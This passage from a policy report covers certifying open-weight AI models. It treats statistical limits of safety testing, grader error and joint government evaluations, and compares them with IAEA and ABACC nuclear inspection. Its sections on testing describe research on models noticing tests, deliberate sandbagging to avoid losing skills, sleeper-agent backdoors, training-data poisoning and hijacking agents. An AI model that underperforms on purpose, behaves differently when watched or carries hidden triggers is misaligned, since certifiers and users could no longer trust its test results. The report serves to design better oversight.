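A certifier can measure how much further training it takes to restore a dangerous ability, up to a stated limit. The certificate would then include that result alongside the developer's own account of how it filtered the training data, because the certifier can't read a list of training documents from the weights.

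### What the certificate should contain

A model's certificate could contain the following fields. The entry for compressed copies draws on the signed record that Liu and Tsai propose.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name, release date and a hash for every released file |
| Compressed copies | The hash of each copy tested, and the recipe, input data and software that produced it |
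| Test conditions | Serving software, settings, instructions to the model and tools it could use |
| Standard | Title and version |
| Scope | Uses, languages and types of input tested, and important ones left out |
| Results | Score, margin of error and pass mark for each requirement |
| Worst case | Capability of a deliberately altered copy, the budget assumed and the test date |
| Filtering | The developer's account, and how much further training the model withstood |
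| Evidence | Whether the testers had only the weights or also training records |
| Issuer | The certifier, the laboratories and who paid |
| Validity | Issue date, expiry date and a web page with the current status |

A certificate should expire even if the model file stays the same. Treatment guidelines change, people invent new attacks on agents, and adversaries learn to get more capability out of old weights. One year would be a sensible initial term, since developers replace their models quickly and the worst-case result could be out of date even sooner. The certificate should lapse earlier if someone finds a serious fault or if the certifier tightens a requirement and the model no longer meets it. A new release from the developer would need its own certificate, even if it kept the old name.

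How much a modified version must re-test should depend on the change:

- A compressed copy that the certifier has not already tested should repeat the behavior tests in every certified language.
- A copy with new instructions or settings should repeat the behavior tests under those conditions, but the worst-case result still applies because the weights are the same.
- A retrained version should repeat all the behavior tests, and the worst-case test too if the new training could have added dangerous skills.

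A model that someone has retrained, even on something as narrow as a national malaria guideline, still needs full behavior tests because narrow training can have broad effects. After Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code, they could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards through such training without noticing, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. Until the retrained version passes the full tests, its maker should be allowed to say only that it started from a certified model.

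Existing copies of a model would keep working after its certificate was withdrawn. Some would be on private, offline machines, and neither the certifier nor the developer would know where all the copies were. The certifier could ask download sites to post a warning, ask approved hosts to stop offering the model, and alert ministries that had registered their copies. A clinic that got its copy on a disk from a colleague would not hear about the withdrawal. If the disk also held the certificate, the clinic could at least see the expiry date.

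## How model behavior can be tested, and what tests miss

The results on a certificate come from samples. A laboratory asks a model some questions, counts the bad answers, and estimates how the model will behave on the much larger number users will ask. This works well for common faults, but rare faults take a very large number of questions to find. A fault that appears only under special conditions can go undetected no matter how many ordinary questions the laboratory asks.

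### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a laboratory asks a model n independent questions about malaria drugs and gets no dangerous answers. Call the true rate of dangerous answers p. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one for which

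(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model doesn't fail in any of a laboratory's trials, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%. CAISI's private set of malicious cyber requests has 30 items, so a model that refused all of them could still comply with nearly 10% of similar requests.

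Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails no more than once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A model may be safe in French and unsafe in Kinyarwanda, so each language needs its own test, and ten languages take 3 million trials. If the certifier wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold together, it needs about 5.3 million. A model that meets these limits could still fail about 100 times a day if users send it 10 million requests a day.

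Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model that fails once in a million requests has a tenth of the failure rate this standard allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. The certifier could allow one failure, but it would then need about 474,000 trials to support the same claim. It should also limit retakes. A model exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so its developer would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

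### Why trials are rarely independent

A laboratory could get 300,000 answers by asking 1,000 questions 300 times each, but those answers would tell it much less than 300,000 different questions would. If a laboratory collects m answers to each question, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With m = 300 and ρ = 0.1, the 300,000 answers give about as much information as 9,700 independent ones, so a clean run would rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,200. The correlation could well be higher, because a question's wording matters so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

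Asking a model the same question many times can reveal harmful answers that a single try misses, because models answer with some randomness. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. More sampling also changed how the models ranked. Llama looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

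Another model graded these answers, over 3 million for each model tested. If the grader had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, a perfectly safe model would have appeared to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo's low score under the same grader suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, but they may still have inflated the figures somewhat.

The test questions also have to resemble the ones people ask. A laboratory can easily collect textbook questions about malaria, but a nurse may type in a hurry, mix two languages and leave out important details. If most real messages are like that, 300,000 textbook questions answered without a failure are weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

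### Forecasting rare failures

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate rare failures with fewer samples. They made a deliberately less safe version of each model, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of answers, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the less safe version gives it with probability q(xᵢ). If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, that answer is counted as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires the model's weights, which the certifier of an open model has.

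Importance sampling gives a better estimate for each question the laboratory asks, but doesn't directly measure the risk from questions it didn't ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated that risk by extrapolation. They measured the probability p of a bad answer to each test question and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Using 900 questions, they forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

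Forecasts that are accurate only to within a factor of ten are too coarse for a pass mark but good enough for a warning. Across all the settings tested, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The method also assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source.

OpenAI has avoided that problem by using real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers took recent conversations, deleted the old model's replies and had a new model write replacements, which they used to forecast how rates of misbehavior would change after release. The forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A certifier would have trouble copying this method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually can't share private conversations with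 outside testers. The developer of an open model also never sees the conversations people have on their own machines. Member governments could instead collect questions from consenting health workers, as researchers did in Rwanda.

### Does the test measure what the standard names?

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice medical exam can show that a model knows the right dose for a child, but not that it will ask for the child's weight before recommending one. If the standard requires a model to give safe medical advice, the exam is a poor test of it, even with many questions.

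In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network advises testers to define what they are measuring before they begin, justify their choice of tasks, and keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final score. The guidance mainly covers tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of agents, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are most of what a behavior certificate would need. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

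Whether a test measures capability or behavior affects even small choices in its design, such as which prompt to use. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the developer that told the model how to lay out its answers. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. The prompt suits a test of the model's best performance, but to certify behavior, a laboratory should use the instructions that the ministry's own system will give the model.

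### Automated graders

People can't read 300,000 answers for every model, so laboratories use another model as a grader. The grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the failures. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, and that the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It will report a failure rate of

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 2.8%.

That is nearly three times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers are safe. A laboratory that knows the grader's error rates can correct the figure, but it needs people to grade a sample of answers to learn those rates, which may differ in each language. NAAIMES recommends checking graders against people on a representative sample and suggests combining several graders.

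For rare failures, people could check every answer that the grader flags. They would also need to check a sample of the answers it passed, where the rule of three applies again. If they read 3,000 of 300,000 passed answers and find no dangerous ones, the rest could still contain about 300.

### Secret questions and repeatable results

Keeping test questions secret helps keep them out of training data, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute and published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), proposes withholding a large share of the questions while publishing how the testers wrote and checked them, which settings they used, and how uncertain the results are. For example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 right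 may be no better. The institute would share sensitive details more fully with trusted governments than with the public.

A certifier could do more to show that it had been fair. Before a test, it could publish a hash of the file of secret questions. When it retired the questions a year later, it could publish the file itself, so that anyone could confirm it hadn't changed the questions after seeing the results. Laboratories in two or three member countries could also run the same questions independently.

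Keeping questions from the developer is easier with open models than with closed ones. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google trial with Singapore's AI safety institute and others, in which protected hardware hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. A certifier of open models would need a system like this only if it also tested closed models for comparison.

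### What happened when governments tested together

Members of the international network have published three joint tests. They were trying to improve their testing methods rather than grade models, so the disagreements between testers are more informative than the models' scores.

| Joint test | Who ran the models | What they tested | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One open model on mathematics, reading and 14 languages | 9.4 points between two countries' scores for the same model |
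| Early 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Two open models on five kinds of harm in ten languages | Grader and people disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese |
| Mid-2025 | Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU | Agents on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and on hacking | Grader and people disagreed on up to 41% of tasks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the 2024 pilot, which used Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored 89.9%, while the British and American teams scored 94.8% and 96.4%. When the teams compared their code and records, they found they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

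The results of the reading test were harder to reconcile. The American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The scores differed because the Americans had put more work into their instructions and told the model to reason step by step, not because any team had made a mistake. With a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed the American team's test and failed the other two, so a standard has to specify the instructions as well as the questions.

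In the second exercise, members translated over 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Acceptable answers were less common when prompts tried to get around the safeguards, and at least one model gave them only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Both models protected privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

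The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreement rates are about as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was trying to measure. Most often, the grader passed an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information. People made mistakes too. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had few annotators.

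The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open model passed 14% to 35%. At a pass rate near 50%, 156 tasks give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The report gives the large model's pass rate in English as 57% in one chapter and 60% in another, which could matter if a certificate depended on that figure.

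An agent could fail this exercise without doing anything harmful, by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. An agent could also seem safe because it was incompetent. On sensitive information, the smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that it was probably worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expected models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A certifier should therefore report both how safely a model behaves in a language and whether it can do ordinary tasks in that language.

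The two automated graders had more trouble judging agents than conversations. On agent tasks, one disagreed with people 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23% to 41%. They generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and annotated the Kiswahili answers, but there is no record of it running the models itself. Kenya's annotators were the people best able to notice a grader's mistakes in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the grader.

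In the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models puzzles to solve, with ten attempts at each. On about half the puzzles in the easier set, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability. Some of the testers' virtual machines also had faults, such as missing files. These faults appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around them, but a developer whose model failed a certification test would have good reason to ask for the test records.

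### Models that notice the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in a clinic. That assumption may fail if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. For a random pair with one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

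A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations in one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Any certifier could try this experiment on an open model, though only Anthropic could do it on Claude.

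A model may also recognize that it is being tested. In the joint exercise, the English records contained at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation, sometimes carrying out a harmful task while warning against doing so in reality. NAAIMES cautions that a model may be aware without saying so, and that measuring silent awareness is an open problem.

More realistic tests should help. In OpenAI's simulations, models mistook real conversations for tests about as rarely as they identified replayed conversations as tests, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They recognized traditional tests more often. This is another reason to collect real questions from clinics.

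### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a British testing organization, demonstrated this in 2024 with an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had a reason to do well, and 34% when it had read that a high score would lead its developer to remove its mathematical skills. Apollo invented that situation to see whether the model would respond to it, so the result doesn't measure how often models sandbag.

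Sandbagging matters most when a body certifies that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American policy institute IAPS, notes that much of the evidence comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. IAPS warns that competition may push developers toward models whose reasoning people can't read.

The British institute tried to catch sandbagging in an exercise that Taylor, Black and colleagues described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones but couldn't do so reliably. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising but also gave misleading results.

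Further training worked better. A single correct example of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. A certifier can report the higher score whatever the reason for the increase, because its worst-case test already involves training a copy of the model. This doesn't work for tests of ordinary behavior, because the training could change the behavior that the certifier wants to measure.

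### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a rare input that makes a model behave in a way that ordinary tests do not reveal. The rule of three is little help in ruling one out. If the trigger were a particular string of eight letters and digits, there would be about 2.8 trillion possibilities, and a laboratory could ask millions of ordinary questions without including it.

For *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), researchers at Anthropic built a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. In a real case, someone other than the developer could be responsible. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. That trigger only made the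 models produce gibberish, and it's unclear whether more harmful behavior would be as easy to plant.

The best-known example of a widely used model changing its behavior in response to irrelevant details may be unintentional. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts included certain political details unrelated to the task. The share of code with serious security flaws rose from 19% without such details to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service can't explain the results.

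The evidence is suggestive but limited. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of details and ran each combination five times. The Tibet figure therefore comes from 250 answers and has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. CrowdStrike also selected this figure from many results, so some of the increase could be chance. The company suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have caused the fault as a side effect, and did not claim that DeepSeek had planted it.

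A certifier can test for this kind of fault without knowing its cause. It can give a model the same task many times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the user's country, religion or employer. The details should include subjects that are sensitive in Washington as well as Beijing. Before publishing any striking result, the certifier should check it on new tasks, in case it arose by chance.

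This won't catch every trigger, and there is a mathematical reason to think no method can. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a model can hide a trigger that works like a digital signature, so only a person with the secret key can produce an input that sets it off. A tester who could find such an input by querying the model could also forge the signature, which cryptographers believe would take an impractical amount of computing.

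"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, in some simple kinds of models, a trigger that changes the model's output can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The paper does not show that this is possible in a large language model, and its proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. Still, a certifier can't promise that a model has no hidden triggers, because there may be no efficient test that finds them all.

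### What access to the weights adds

A tester who can only send questions to a model sees only its answers. With the weights, the tester can also calculate the probability of each answer, observe and alter the model's internal activity, and train it further. Importance sampling and the training test for sandbagging both require the weights.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that testers' access to a model can greatly affect what they find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model, and it failed. The experiment was small and used only one model. The training data may also have helped as much as the weights did, and the certifier of an open model often won't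 have that data.

Methods for finding triggers are improving too. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models in which a trigger produced a fixed response. The scanner needs the model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model the researchers tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

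Researchers planted nearly all the faults in these experiments themselves, because they needed to know the right answer to score the methods. A capable adversary might plant something quite different. Suppose that 1 in 100 models has a trigger. If a scanner catches 88% of triggers, a clean scan cuts the chance that a particular model has one from 1% to about 0.1%. If it catches only 10% of the triggers that real adversaries use, the chance is still 0.9%. No one knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, so a certifier should run such scans and report the results without treating a clean one as proof that a model has no trigger.

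### Which claims a certifier could support

Claims that a model resists attack have a similar problem, because attackers keep looking for new methods. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. But attacks worked much more often on some models than on others, so a certifier could still compare them.

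The table ranks claims from the best supported to those that no certifier should make.

| Claim | Support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| These files gave these answers in this test | Very strong | Hashes and complete records |
| The model fails on less than 1% of questions like these | Strong | Hundreds of independent questions in each language, with people checking the grades |
| This model fails more often than that one | Strong if the gap is large | The same questions, settings and graders for both |
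| The model will fail on less than 1% of questions in members' clinics | Moderate | Real questions, and a model that doesn't behave differently in tests |
| The model resisted a stated set of attacks | Moderate, for those attacks only | Skilled attackers and a recent test |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Moderate to weak | Further training of a copy, up to a stated budget |
| The model fails less than once in 100,000 requests | Weak | Hundreds of thousands of varied questions, or a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten |
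| The testers found no hidden triggers | Weak as evidence that none exist | How closely real triggers resemble those in experiments |
| The model has no hidden triggers | None | No known test can show this |
| No one can make the model misbehave | None | Attackers can invent new methods and alter the weights |

The wording matters for claims near the bottom. A certifier can truthfully say "We searched for triggers with these methods and found none," which is somewhat useful to a ministry, but it would be guessing if it said the similar-sounding "This model is free of hidden triggers."

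## Access to evidence: lessons from nuclear safeguards

A laboratory can download an open model and test it without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's cooperation to see the training data or the results of internal tests that went badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has decades of experience with this problem. Under a system known as nuclear safeguards, its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they can enter a country only if its government lets them in.

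### How the IAEA checks a declaration

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then count items such as fuel assemblies, measure some of them, and compare their findings with the declared figures and the operator's records. Nuclear Engineering International describes this process, called nuclear material accountancy, as the agency's basic method.

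To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

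These thresholds are partly a matter of judgment. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates that a country with moderate skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb from 3.5 kg of plutonium or 9 kg of weapon-grade uranium. If these estimates are right, a government could take enough for a bomb without reaching the amount inspectors aim to detect.

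Accountancy works by simple subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the answer would be zero. This works well at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies, but less well at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan reported a gap of 206 kg that had built up over 25 years at its Tokai plant, though it later accounted for most of it.

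Nuclear inspectors use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras to record what happens between visits, so they don't have to measure everything again each time. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where a few microscopic particles can reveal that someone once enriched uranium in the room.

The IAEA drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied nuclear safeguards in 2024. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT, including the United States and China, its conclusions covered only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A certifier of open models would have to focus on two of those five states, since most of the models it tested would be American or Chinese.

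### What inspectors missed and what they found

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made it accept much more intrusive inspections. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq's accounts of its declared material had been largely accurate, but the agency had few ways to check whether Iraq had declared everything.

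The agency did better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency's chemists could check the date because plutonium-241 steadily decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up to about 5% of the remaining plutonium-241 after one year and 10% after two. The samples indicated at least three operations.

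The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two sites where it suspected, partly from American satellite photographs, that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea accused the agency of serving Washington, refused access, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught a false declaration but couldn't make the government correct it.

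In 1997 the agency's board responded to these cases by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state declares more of its activities and admits inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. According to an IAEA brochure hosted by the American Nuclear Society, 136 states have brought one into force. The agency also began to consider all its information about a state together instead of judging each facility separately. Some members were wary of this change, and the agency answered their requests for clarification in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

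The run-up to the Iraq war tested the honesty of the International Atomic Energy Agency. On March 7, 2003, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of renewed inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. He added that documents the United States had supplied about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. ElBaradei took some personal risk in contradicting the United States, which had forced out the head of the chemical weapons agency the year before. The United States invaded Iraq anyway, and its own search team later found that Iraq had not revived the program.

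### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its nuclear safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections and decided to withdraw its inspectors.

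According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. That would contain at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of the stockpile but has been unable to check any of it since the attacks began.

The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. The board then passed another resolution, after which Iran ended its agreement on access. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel renewed their attacks in February 2026. The IAEA (2026) reported that by June it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning it could no longer connect its old measurements with what might be there now.

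An interim agreement between the United States and Iran seemed likely to bring inspectors back. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, said in June that inspections were "going to happen". The day before, Iran's foreign ministry had said that no visits to the bombed sites were scheduled. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran said in November that talks about monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant.

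Commercial satellite images have been a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

Iran also says that inspections could help its enemies. In November it told member states that the United States, as a member of the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found, and that there was no guarantee it wouldn't use the information for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out, but the fear has a precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a different UN team's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

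A Chinese AI developer might similarly worry that its training records would reach American competitors or officials. This is one of the better arguments for a non-aligned certifier, which could promise that neither the US nor the Chinese government would see the records. The certifier would still have to keep them from its own members' governments, some of which share intelligence with the US or China.

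### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil developed uranium enrichment in secret, largely under military rule. Both had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they thought it favored the countries that already had nuclear weapons. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil announced the same in 1987. By then both had civilian presidents, who began to visit each other's nuclear sites. Brazil's José Sarney toured Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín toured a Brazilian one the next year.

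In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspectorate in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country examine the other's facilities. Most inspectors work for nuclear organizations in their own countries, and ABACC borrows them for inspections. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and pays half of the budget.

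The two governments could have been tempted to protect each other, so outsiders needed another check. In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect the same nuclear material as ABACC. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

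ABACC's inspections are credible mainly because the inspectors have a reason to be thorough. If Brazil built a bomb in secret, Argentina would be among the countries most threatened by it. Each country also has a reason to be fair, because the other will soon be inspecting it. No nuclear power, including the United States, has a vote in ABACC. The IAEA makes collusion harder.

Still, ABACC has had an easier job than the inspectors in Iraq or North Korea. Argentina and Brazil had already spent years building trust when its inspections began, and neither seems to have been determined to get a bomb. ABACC's clean record therefore doesn't show that it would catch a government that was determined to get one. Neither country has adopted the Additional Protocol, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted their arrangement in 2011 as a temporary alternative.

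In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. Under a compromise, the centrifuges stayed behind panels while inspectors checked the pipes around them and measured the uranium going in and out. Testing a model's behavior is similar, because a laboratory can measure the model's outputs without learning how the developer built it.

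A certifier could not copy ABACC exactly, because most of the certifier's members don't make leading models and would have nothing for the others to inspect. But it could have laboratories from rival countries test each model together, for example one from Japan and one from a country that signed the WAICO agreement, with each free to publish a dissent. If both found that a Chinese model was safe, readers would have more reason to believe it than if only one had. The two countries might both overlook faults in a model they wanted to use, so they should publish enough of their records for others to check their findings.

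### Where models differ from uranium

A certifier can examine a model's released files without the visas or invitations that IAEA inspectors need, and no government can delay its access while evidence is removed. A published hash also lets the certifier detect changes to the files, much as seals and cameras help inspectors detect tampering with nuclear material.

Nuclear accountancy works because material can't be in two places at once. If 25 kg is missing from a store, it must be somewhere else, or the records are wrong. But someone can copy a model a thousand times, and nothing will be missing from the original. A model's answers also don't have to add up to a known total. A thousand good answers about malaria can support a statistical estimate of whether the next one will be good, but they can't guarantee it.

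Behavior also has no unit like the kilogram. Inspectors in Isfahan and Resende mean the same thing by 25 kg of uranium-235, but a 1% rate of unsafe answers depends on the questions, the language and the grader. A certifier can reduce this problem by fixing all three in its standard. Experts dispute the significant quantity, which is also a convention, but it has given inspectors a common goal for decades.

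*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that someone who verifies an AI system's abilities may need abilities comparable to the system's own. Nuclear inspectors don't face this difficulty when they count centrifuges. The problem is serious for tests of advanced hacking or biology, where a weak tester may not know how to draw out what the model can do. It matters less for much of what a health ministry needs. A pharmacist can recognize a dangerous dose without matching the model in other ways, and testers can use other models to help.

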